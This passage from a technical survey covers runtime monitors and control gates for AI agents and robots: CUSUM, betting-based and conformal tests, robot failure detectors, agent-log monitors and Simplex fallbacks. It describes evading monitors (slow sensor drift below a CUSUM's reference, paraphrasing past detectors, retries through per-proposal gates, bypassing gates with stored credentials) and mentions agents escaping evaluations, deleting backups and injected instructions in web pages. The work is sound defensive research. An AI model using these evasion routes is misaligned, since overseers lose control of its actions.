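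These methods require access to a model's activations, which most companies that rent a model over the internet don't have. The barriers are also specific to one model, so a new version needs new ones. Making them is quick for small models. For Gemma-2-9B, collecting the activations took up to an hour and training the barriers took up to ten minutes.

To protect an agent, the labels would have to describe the outcomes of its actions. ReGuard obtained such outcomes from a simulator, and they could in principle be used to label the activations that preceded each action. The barriers could then warn of a bad purchase while the agent is still generating the click, but they would miss harms that the simulator doesn't model.

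## Detecting faults and drift from signals over time

A barrier or a gate checks one moment at a time, but some faults only show up over many steps. A robot arm might hesitate slightly more than usual throughout a task, or an agent might gradually drift away from its goal. Statistics and signal processing have methods for detecting such changes in noisy data.

### False alarms and missed detections

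A hypothesis test chooses between two explanations of the data. For a monitor, the null hypothesis is that the run is normal, and the alternative is that something has gone wrong. The monitor computes a score from the data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is an alarm on a normal run, and a missed detection is a faulty run with no alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, so only a better score can reduce both.

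The AUROC, a common measure of the score itself, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Chen applies this framework to generative AI, for instance to test whether a prompt is an attempt to get around a model's safety training or whether a machine generated an image. Whether an answer is harmful depends on context and has no formula, unlike the presence of an aircraft in radar, which is a physical fact. Chen therefore adds a judge, a function that takes the prompt and the answer and returns 0 or 1 as a stand-in for the truth.

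The judge can be a list of keywords or another language model. A keyword judge that treats every "Sorry" as a refusal will miss a harmful answer that contains the word, and a language model judge can be biased. Errors in the judge's labels make the detector's measured error rates less reliable. A detector that matches every label will miss any harmful answer that the judge labeled safe.

One of Chen's examples is Gradient Cuff, which detects prompts designed to bypass safety training. It relies on the finding that small random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model often make the model start refusing a disguised harmful request, but usually don't make it refuse an ordinary one. Gradient Cuff estimates how sharply the refusal rate changes and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which its designers set using harmless prompts.

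An opponent can also alter the data to evade detection. In Chen's tests, a detector that used word probabilities to identify machine-written text had an AUROC of 0.887. After another model paraphrased the text, its AUROC fell to 0.442, worse than guessing. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, stayed at about 0.86.

These examples all concern single prompts, texts or images. For agents and robots, Chen says only that control-based signal processing "may be a promising direction". The framework provides terms for describing how to monitor an agent, but the tests that track a process over time come from other work.

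### Why repeated tests need care

Suppose a monitor runs a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after each of an agent's 200 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of no false alarm in a safe run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the monitor interrupts about 87% of safe runs.

Successive steps usually resemble each other, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount. If the steps were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole run at 5% would require a rate of about 0.026% per step. A threshold that strict would miss a small fault, even one that lasted the whole run.

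### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and looks for small changes that persist. It keeps a running total *S* of how far the score *x* exceeds a reference value *k*, and never lets the total fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. Suppose an agent's risk score is normally 0.2 and rises to 0.6 after a fault. With *k* = 0.4 and *h* = 1.0, the total develops like this:

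| Steps after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The alarm comes five steps after the change. A single spike to 0.9 would add 0.5, and the total would return to zero three steps later. The last time the total was zero is also an estimate of when the fault began.

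Doubling the threshold to 2.0 would make false alarms rarer but delay this alarm to the tenth step. The reference value determines which changes the test can detect. At the original threshold, a rise to 0.45 would take 20 steps to detect, and a sustained rise to 0.39 would never trigger the alarm.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the model's uncertainty about each token in a prompt. The test looks for a stretch of tokens with unusually high uncertainty, which could be a suffix added by an attack program.

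Choosing *h* for a given false-alarm rate is harder for text than for a factory machine. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that the classic methods assume the normal data follow a known or simple distribution. Prompts and answers don't follow one, so engineers have to learn what is normal from examples.

### Tests that stay valid at every step

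Another approach compares two explanations as evidence arrives. Suppose a verifier, a model that checks an agent's work, rates each step as good or poor. It rates 20% of the steps poor in runs that succeed and 60% in runs that fail. The monitor starts with *M* = 1. A poor rating is three times as likely in a failing run, so it multiplies *M* by 3. A good rating is half as likely in a failing run (40% against 80%), so it multiplies *M* by 0.5.

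In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so *M* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler ever multiplies the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A monitor that raises the alarm when *M* reaches 20 can therefore check after every step and still interrupt at most 5% of successful runs. Three poor ratings in a row at the start of a run would trigger the alarm, since 3³ = 27.

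The guarantee requires the exact probabilities, which nobody knows for a real agent. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) estimate these probabilities from past runs that people or programs have labelled as correct or incorrect. A simple classifier for each step turns the verifier's scores so far into an estimate of *M*. Because the estimate can be wrong, they replace the threshold of 20 with one based on a separate set of successful calibration runs. They record the highest *M* in each of these runs and choose a threshold high enough that, with high probability over the choice of those runs, the false-alarm rate stays below the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that this weakens the exact guarantee to one that holds for most choices of calibration runs.

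With their settings, a total limit of 5% requires at least 116 successful runs for the threshold alone. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

Tests of the method used agents that solved mathematics problems or answered questions. The table gives results for HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with the false-alarm limit set at 40%.

| Method | Failing runs caught (%) | Successful runs interrupted (%) |
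|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84 | 60 |
| Estimated *M* with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84 | 41 |
| Estimated *M* with a calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 78 | 31 |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 36 | 12 |

Only the last two methods stayed within the limit. E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs as the calibrated verifier score, partly because the calibrated score stayed far below the limit.

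With a limit of 30%, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run on a set of mathematics problems, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Stopping early also ended some runs that would have reached correct answers. At one setting, the agent used 84% of the original tokens, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

A limit of 30% or 40% may suit an operator who wants to save computing time, but it would be too high for an alarm that calls a person. The failures in these tests were wrong answers, and Sadhuka and colleagues name detecting harmful runs as a possible future use.

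### What conformal prediction bounds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without a probability model. Suppose an operator scores each of 99 safe runs by the highest value the monitor reached during the run. For a false-alarm level of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If a new safe run is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. Because the score covers the whole run, checking at every step doesn't raise this probability.

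The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 runs. The true rate lies between 3% and 7% for about two thirds of these sets. An operator who needs more certainty can use a stricter threshold, as E-valuator does.

The bound does not limit missed failures. A monitor that scored every run at random would also satisfy it but miss about 95% of failures. Bounding missed failures requires calibrating on recorded failures instead, as Mootz and colleagues do with hazards.

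When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it flags only 5% of safe runs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fail, and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also raises about 495 false alarms on the 9,900 safe runs, so only 14% of its alarms are real. This share shrinks as failures become rarer.

The bound also stops holding when conditions change, because new runs no longer resemble the calibration runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the two kinds of test together. A change detector monitors the data for a shift, and when it raises an alarm, the operator stops using the old threshold and calibrates a new one. This is sensible, but the operator has no valid threshold until there are enough new safe runs to calibrate one.

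### Failure detectors for robot policies

Most of the recent failure detectors for learned robot policies combine a score with a conformal threshold. Their developers report results in different ways, so the figures in this table can't be used to rank the detectors.

| Detector | Signal | Training and calibration data | Detection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (2024) | disagreement between successive plans, and a model's judgement of the video | successful runs | 10 of 10 failures on a real robot, 1 false alarm in 10 successes | 9.6 seconds into the run on average |
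| FAIL-Detect (2025) | unfamiliar images and robot states (best score) | successful runs | balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware | usually before a successful run would have ended |
| SAFE (2025) | the VLA's internal activations | successful and failed runs | AUROC of 0.78 on new simulated tasks | in some tests, near or before the failure time marked by a person |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 50%.

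Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built Sentinel from two monitors. Many robot policies plan several actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. The first monitor samples many versions of each plan, measures how much successive sets differ where they overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. The total grows quickly if the plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

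A robot that acts consistently but puts an object in the wrong place would pass this test. Sentinel therefore also shows a video of the run to GPT-4o, which judges whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to stop a robot from knocking something over but acceptable for detecting one that has stalled. In simulations where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, the consistency test alone caught 44% of failures, and the two together caught 93%.

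The real-robot test included only ten failures and ten successes. The team calibrated the consistency test on ten successful runs, too few for conformal prediction to support a false-alarm level below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not predict them. The 9.6 seconds is the time since the start of the run, so it doesn't show how much warning an operator would get.

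*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect and compares several scores that need no examples of failure. The best score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce values far too large for such noise. The threshold varies during the task because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be suspicious while the arm is moving freely.

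The accuracies in the table are averages of whichever score did best in each condition. An operator has to choose one score in advance, so they should expect somewhat lower accuracy. FAIL-Detect's best score took about 0.04 seconds to compute, while Sentinel's consistency test took 1.45 seconds in the same setup. Sentinel's test also usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended.

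Xu and colleagues also tested a conformal threshold under changed conditions. They calibrated it on a robot folding a neatly placed towel, then crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. With most scores, the monitor flagged many more successful runs, in some cases nearly all of them. The robot still folded some towels, but more slowly and with jerkier movements, so its scores rose. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but the operator has to know that the setting has changed.

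A monitor that flags anything unfamiliar is poorly suited to a VLA, because people use VLAs for their ability to attempt new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on the VLA's activations from both successful and failed runs. The activations during failures on different tasks tend to fall in the same region, so the network can detect failures on tasks it wasn't trained on. The network takes less than a millisecond per step. On new tasks in simulation, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. That is useful but far from reliable, since a failed run scores lower than a successful one in about a fifth of comparisons. SAFE's threshold is set using familiar tasks, so the conformal bound doesn't strictly apply to new ones.

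Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for unfamiliar observations together with high uncertainty about the next action, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does. One of them can respond before the robot's movements become erratic. It was tested on six real-world tasks, with roughly 80 runs per policy. Combining detectors this way catches more failures, but it also produces the false alarms of both. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates its detector on deliberately altered scenes, so that changed conditions differ less from the detector's training and calibration data.

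Measuring warning time requires knowing when each failure began. For *FailureSpot* (2026), people reviewed the recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. The marks show whether an alarm came before or after the failure began. An alarm long before that point may be a false alarm that happened to precede a failure, so a very long average warning time is not always a good sign.

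### Monitors for tool-using agents

Similar methods can monitor an agent's log. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that is trained only on healthy runs and never calls a language model. At each step, it records a numerical summary of the text, the uncertainty of the agent's model about its words, and details such as which tool the agent called and how long it took. A small network predicts these numbers for the next step. The monitor adds up the prediction errors with a separate CUSUM for each of the three kinds of data and raises an alarm if any total crosses the threshold. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

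Dubey tested the monitor mainly on small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and deliberately introduced most of the faults. The table shows how often the monitor caught each type of fault across nine sets of runs with real tools.

| Fault | Runs caught (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100 |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100 |
| The agent drifts from its goal | 66–86 in four of five sets |
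| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50 |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20 |

In Dubey's example runs, the alarm came one step after the fault began. The monitor detects odd behaviour well but false content poorly, because an agent that summarises the wrong document still behaves normally. Adding measurements of the content, such as whether a result is valid data and resembles the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

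CUSUM also needs time to accumulate evidence. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures with its false-alarm rate capped at 5%, no more than random alarms would. Its AUROC was 0.745, so its scores contained some information about failures, but in 61% of the failures the run ended within three steps of onset. Only 7% of the failures had at least nine steps after onset, and the monitor caught about half of those.

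Thresholds also don't carry over between models. When calibrated on one small model, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs, and its AUROC was close to 0.5. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with long dialogues. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one new model and 1 of 18 on another. Ordinary long dialogues add a difficulty that this test excluded. Their answer quality declines from the first turn, so even the runs that define "normal" contain drift.

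For some faults, a few lines of ordinary code work better than a statistical monitor. Dubey wrote a program that recalculates the agent's final total from the results its tools returned. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. When the program also checked that the agent had made every required tool call, it caught 96% of failures.

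Such a program needs no calibration, but it works only where a correct result can be calculated, so it could not tell whether an agent had written a misleading email. Dubey also tested a language model as a judge. It caught 55% of failures, with false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. The judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context, all of which the monitor caught. Since the two miss different faults, it makes sense to use both. These results come from a single-author preprint and need independent confirmation.

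### Sensors that report false values

The monitors described so far assume that the measurements are reliable. If an attacker or a defect changes a sensor's readings, the controller may work as designed but act on false information. Control engineers check for such changes by comparing each reading with the value that a model of the system predicts. The difference is called the residual.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a distant wall at 0.5 m/s and measures the distance ten times a second. If the last reading was 20.00 metres, the next should be 19.95. A reading of 19.94 leaves a residual of 1 centimetre, which may be ordinary noise. A reading of 20.45 leaves a residual of half a metre, so either the sensor is wrong or the robot has not moved as the model predicted, but the residual alone doesn't show which. Cao and Bansal's filter for the slippery patch used the same kind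 of error to detect a faulty world model.

If an attacker shifts the reading upward by a small amount at every step, such as 5 millimetres, no single residual stands out. A CUSUM with a reference of 3 millimetres and a threshold of 20 millimetres gains 2 millimetres per step and raises the alarm after ten steps, when the reading is 5 centimetres too high. But an attacker who knows these settings can choose to add 2 millimetres per step instead, which, leaving noise aside, never triggers the alarm. After 25 seconds, the reading is half a metre too high. The test limits how fast an attacker can mislead the robot without being detected, but this limit helps only if another measurement corrects the error in time.

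Redundant sensors can provide that correction. Suppose three sensors measure the same distance and report 1.00, 1.02 and 3.00 metres. The mean is 1.67 metres, which would let the robot drive into a wall about a metre away. The median is 1.02 metres, and it would be the same if the third sensor reported 3,000 metres. When only one of the three readings is false, the median always lies within the range of the other two.

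If two of the three sensors report 3.00 metres, the median is 3.00 metres whatever the third reports. If two of four sensors report 1 metre and the other two report 3, the readings alone don't show which pair is corrupted. A system therefore needs at least 2*q* + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to tolerate *q* corrupted ones, so that the uncorrupted sensors are in the majority.

A similar limit applies when sensors measure different things, such as distance, speed and wheel rotation. Removing any 2*q* sensors must leave enough information to determine the state. Otherwise, two different states could produce readings that differ in only 2*q* sensors, and an attacker who controls half of those could make the two states indistinguishable. The limit counts corrupted sensors, so meeting it gives little protection if one software flaw affects them all.

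An attacker can also record a minute of normal readings and play them back. If the robot is repeating a routine movement, the replayed data may agree with the model's predictions and produce small residuals. To expose the replay, the controller adds a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands. The recording contains the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one.

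For example, suppose the controller nudges the robot forwards (+) or backwards (−) at random, and the last four nudges were +, −, −, +. Live readings show small movements in the same pattern. A recording might show +, +, −, −, which matches the nudges in only two of four places, as a random pattern would on average.

Noise makes the comparison slower. If each nudge changes the reading by 1 millimetre and the noise is typically 5 millimetres, it takes about 400 readings, or 40 seconds, to separate live data from a replay by four standard deviations. Nudges that change the reading by 2 millimetres need only 100 readings but disturb the robot more. The method also fails against an attacker who can read the commands and simulate their effects, and who can then add the current pattern to the false readings.

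### False text given to an agent

An agent's observations are often text, which an attacker can also falsify. Residuals can still be used when the effect of an action is predictable. If a shopping agent removes a $20 item, the total should fall by $20, and if it deletes a file, the file should disappear from the folder. Dubey tested a simple check of this type, which checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted context, nearly all within one step. A false value in the correct form would pass. No comparable model predicts what a stranger's email or an unfamiliar web page should contain.

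Taking the median also works for numbers and other simple facts. An agent that looks up a price in three independent places can ignore one false answer. However, web pages often copy each other, so three agreeing pages may have a single source. Instructions are harder to handle because paragraphs of text have no median. If two pages describe a product and a third contains an instruction to send the user's files to a certain address, the other two don't contradict the instruction, and the agent may follow it.

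An AI agent's software can also detect replayed data more directly than a robot can. It can attach a fresh random number to each request and require the tool to return it with a digital signature. This proves that the reply is new and comes from the expected tool, but not that its content is true or harmless. A genuine mail server, for example, will deliver an email that contains a malicious instruction. Limiting what the agent may do with untrusted text protects against such attacks more reliably than testing the text.

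## Handing control to a trusted fallback

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it in time. In the Simplex architecture, a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify takes over when the main controller is about to create a situation the backup could not handle. Lui Sha and his colleagues published the design in the 1990s as a way to upgrade control software in a running system without having to trust the new version. Operators who replace an agent's underlying model every few months have the same problem. Running an unverified controller under a trusted gate that can switch to a verified fallback is known as runtime assurance.

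### How the handover works

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state at the end of that action, with an allowance for measurement errors.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from the predicted state. If so, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback takes over at once.
5. When the danger has passed, the monitor returns control to the unverified controller.

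As with the safety filters described earlier, each approved action leaves the system in a state where the fallback still works, so the fallback can take over if the next proposal fails the check.

Fighter aircraft already use this principle. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in its F-16s in 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system continually compares a predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

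A simplified calculation shows when the monitor must hand over control. Suppose the aircraft flies at 250 m/s in a 20-degree dive, losing about 86 metres of height per second. Rolling level takes one second, so the aircraft loses 86 metres before it starts to pull up. Pulling up at 5 g bends its path into an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres, and it loses another 96 metres before it levels out. The recovery therefore needs about 182 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft descends almost nine metres between checks, so the monitor must hand over before the height falls below about 191 metres.

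The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That is unusually strong evidence for a safety mechanism, although a count of rescues is not a failure rate. The designers ranked avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions, so the system acts as late as it can. If it kept interrupting normal low flying, pilots would switch it off.

Standards for industrial robots contain a similar calculation. Under speed and separation monitoring, a method in ISO's 2016 specification TS 15066, a robot must stay far enough from people to stop before contact. The required distance is the sum of how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot moves in that time, and allowances for sensor error and for how far a person can reach in before the sensor responds. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the standard's usual assumption,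 and a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 15 centimetres while braking. The distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, or 1.09 metres with 20 centimetres of allowances. If the person were running at 3 m/s, the required distance would be 1.65 metres, so the protection depends on the assumed speed.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If it did so as soon as the check passed, the main controller would often cause the same problem again, and control would flip back and forth. A thermostat avoids such rapid switching by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Engineers can likewise require a larger safety margin for returning control than for handing it over, or a minimum time under the fallback. A language-model agent also has to reread the state of the system when it regains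 control, because the fallback has changed it. If the agent's transcript is unchanged, it may repeat the proposal that led to the handover.

### What a fallback is, and when stopping does harm

The fallback gives up performance to be predictable, and it does not have to do the main controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the capability, but it keeps its authority over the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The paper's examples of fallbacks include emergency braking, a safe hover and driving at restricted speed. For software, the closest equivalents are undoing changes and withdrawing permissions.

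| System | Fallback | What it depends on | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | brake, or pull over | brakes, and a free place to stop | the car stops on a railway crossing |
| Drone | hover, then land | battery charge and clear ground | it hovers until the battery is empty |
| Robot arm | hold its pose | power or mechanical brakes | the arm has pinned someone's hand |
| Database agent | roll back the transaction | an intact record of the changes | other systems have already acted on them |
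| Agent with tools | revoke its access | credentials the agent can't change | the agent has taken a server offline for an update |

Several of these failures come from stopping a process halfway. A bank's database treats a transfer as a single transaction, so if the process stops after taking money from one account, the database returns it to that account. An agent that makes the same transfer through two separate websites lacks this protection, so if the operator revokes its access between the two steps, the money leaves the first account without reaching the second. The right fallback therefore depends on how far the task has progressed. Stopping is safe before the first step, but after that a small trusted program may have to complete the transfer or reverse it.

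The fallback also has to remain available. An agent short of disk space might delete old snapshots of a database, which does no immediate harm. But if the fallback restores the database from those snapshots, it will no longer work. A monitor that applies the Simplex condition would reject the deletion, whereas one that checks only for immediate damage would approve it.

A learned fallback such as ReGuard's can handle more situations than a fixed rule, but Simplex requires one that somebody has verified.

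### Why a second try weakens the gate

The usual analysis of Simplex assumes one controller that makes one proposal at a time, but generative models often produce several plans and pick one, or try again after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026), a theoretical draft, shows that this selection and retrying can undermine a gate that tests each proposal separately.

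Suppose a gate wrongly admits each bad proposal 5% of the time, its errors are independent, and all of the agent's proposals are bad. The probability that it admits at least one of ten proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. For fifty proposals, the probability is about 0.92. Even an agent that isn't hostile can get a bad proposal admitted this way if it keeps trying different ideas.

If the gate's errors never coincide, ten tries lead to a wrong admission with probability 0.50, which is worse than if the errors were independent. If its errors always coincide, retries don't raise the probability above 0.05. A gate that uses one language model to judge similar proposals probably falls between these cases, but its error rate on single proposals doesn't show where. LEASH's gates, for example, score one proposal at a time and let the planner look for an alternative.

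The problem remains when some proposals are good. Suppose nine in ten are bad, and the gate admits 5% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it admits 45 bad ones and 95 good ones. If the agent keeps proposing actions until the gate admits one, the action it carries out is bad 32% of the time.

An operator could limit the number of tries and tighten the test to match. With at most fifty tries, an error rate of 0.1% per proposal keeps the chance of any error at or below 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But a stricter test will reject more good proposals.

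### Certifying a whole set of actions

The draft's remedy is for the gate to work out a set of permitted actions without relying on the agent's proposals. Wan and colleagues call an action viable if it keeps the system within its safety rules and leaves the fallback usable. The gate has to limit the probability that its set contains any non-viable action. If the agent proposes an action from the set, that action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

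The number of proposals the agent tries then makes no difference, because a bad proposal can get through only if the set contains a bad action. If it does, a worst-case agent that knows the true state will choose one. The highest probability of a bad action over all possible agents therefore equals the probability that the set contains a bad action. Certifying the set is thus necessary and sufficient for a limit that holds for every agent. It is not necessary for safety itself, because an uncertified action may still be harmless.

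A robot that can brake at 1 m/s² measures its distance from a wall as 2 metres, give or take 10 centimetres. At 1.9 m/s it can stop within 1.81 metres, which is short enough even if the wall is only 1.9 metres away, so the gate can permit every speed up to 1.9 m/s. However many speeds the planner considers, an unsafe one gets through only if the true distance lies outside the measured range. For an agent that cleans up disks, the gate could permit only deletions of folders for which a program has verified a second copy.

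The risks of the individual steps add up over a run:

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Here ᾱₜ is the limit on the probability of a faulty set at step *t*, *T* is the number of steps, and η is the design risk, meaning the probability that the fallback or the analysis behind it fails. A step risk of 0.0001 adds up to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, which a robot receiving 20 commands a second completes in 50 seconds. To keep the total over those steps at 0.001, the step risk would have to be 0.000001, before adding η.

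Wan and colleagues show how to avoid the sum. If the gate's estimate of the state comes with a range that contains the true state throughout the run with probability 1 − Γ, and a fixed calculation permits only actions that are viable everywhere in that range, the bound becomes Γ + η. The range has to cover all parts of the state together, because thirteen separate 95% ranges with independent errors are all correct only 51% of the time.

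The bound stays the same if the operator replaces the agent in the middle of a run, even with a hostile one. A worse agent triggers the fallback more often and gets less done, but the operator needs no new safety argument. This guarantee requires the error limit on the state estimate to hold whatever the agent does. A conformal threshold calibrated on one agent's runs does not ensure this by itself, since a new agent may lead the system into different situations. The draft contains no experiment and does not say how to calculate which actions are viable. A formula is enough for a braking robot, but this calculation is most of the work of applying the method to an office assistant.

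### When two situations look the same

A certified set can also be too small to be useful. The agent described earlier deleted a company's only backups from a folder called "active". If the gate receives the same information for that folder as for a folder of temporary files, it can block disastrous deletions only by blocking harmless ones at the same rate. If it approves 90% of the harmless deletions, it also approves 90% of the disastrous ones.

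The second theorem in the draft extends this to partial information:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the limit on the probability of a faulty set in the dangerous case, and β is the highest acceptable probability of refusing the action in the harmless case. δ measures how well the gate's information separates the two cases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any possible observation in the two cases, so it is 0 if the cases look identical and 1 if they never look alike. If the file names give δ = 0.8 and ᾱ is 1%, the gate must refuse at least 19% of the harmless deletions.

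The proof is that the gate's decision depends only on its information, so its approval rates in the two cases can differ by at most δ. A better classifier can't remove this limit, and repeated checks don't help if none of them can separate the cases. Mootz and colleagues measured the same conflict in filters for robots, where an encoder had discarded the position of an obstacle.

Engineers can still operate safely. They can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for instance by keeping backups on a server the agent can't reach. The gate can also permit an action acceptable in both cases, such as moving the folder to another disk. If no such action exists, the gate can leave the decision to the fallback. A new source of information, such as the backup program's own records, would raise δ.

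### Ways around the gate

All of this assumes that the agent can't bypass the gate. If it can act directly with probability *p*, the probability of a violation is at least *p* times the rate at which the agent would choose harmful actions, and nothing limits that rate.

A robot can meet the assumption fairly easily if all motor commands pass through one controller. An agent that can run code has many more ways to act. It may find a stored password, call another service over the network or schedule a script for later. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, notes that in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems. It is safer to keep the credentials in the gate, so that the agent has none to use elsewhere, and to block all network connections except those the gate opens. Even then, the theorem covers only a single gate,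 and Wan and colleagues note that separate gates on separate channels would require a new analysis.

A bypass can also be part of the gate's own rules. If a company skips the check whenever the agent reports high confidence, an agent that always reports high confidence is never checked. Information from the agent is harmless if it can only shrink the set of permitted actions, for example when the gate removes actions that the agent considers risky. If the information can enlarge the set, the gate must stay reliable even when the information is false.

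### Safe driving that fails the mission

A fallback designed to prevent collisions won't stop a car from driving safely to the wrong place. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds the mission to the monitor's check. A simulated car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal with limited fuel. Before each command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

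The researchers introduced faults into the high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran each method 108 times. Missions succeeded 44% of the time both without any protection and with an ordinary Simplex system, which detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about the mission. The new monitor raised the success rate to 73%. When it looked only one step ahead, the rate was 52%. With four steps, the rate was already 72%, and the monitor used the fallback about a third as often as with one.

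The fallback engaged in all 30 failed runs but was not enough, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. Slowing down in a lane does not bring a car back to a missed checkpoint, and it did not always keep the car safe in dense traffic. This controller was not a verified fallback by the Simplex standard. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system needs stronger recovery and the ability to plan a new route.

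In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a learned driving policy replaced the rule-based planner. The policy's success rate was 28% without the monitor and 75% with it, close to the result with the original planner. This fits the idea that a gate can work with different controllers, though the test measured completed missions, not the worst case that Wan and colleagues analyse.

### Letting the fallback use learned information

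A simple fallback often intervenes when it doesn't need to. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues try to reduce these unnecessary interventions by letting the trusted and untrusted parts of a driverless car exchange information.

The work builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which protects a car when its neural network misses an obstacle. A conventional program also looks for obstacles, using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. If the program finds an obstacle that the network has missed, the car makes an emergency stop. Geometry guarantees that the program detects any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *x* is the distance to the obstacle and *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, it would detect a half-metre obstacle from 20 metres away. A car that brakes at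 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 51 km/h, ignoring reaction time, so the guarantee also sets a speed limit.

This program can't determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, so it also stops for vehicles parked beside the road. Synergistic Simplex gives it the lane markings that the neural network detects. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. The trusted program can also send the planner the constraint that a plan violates and request a new plan. If the new plan also fails, the fallback takes over.

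In the main tests, Bansal and colleagues made a simulated car ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs per setting.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
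| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

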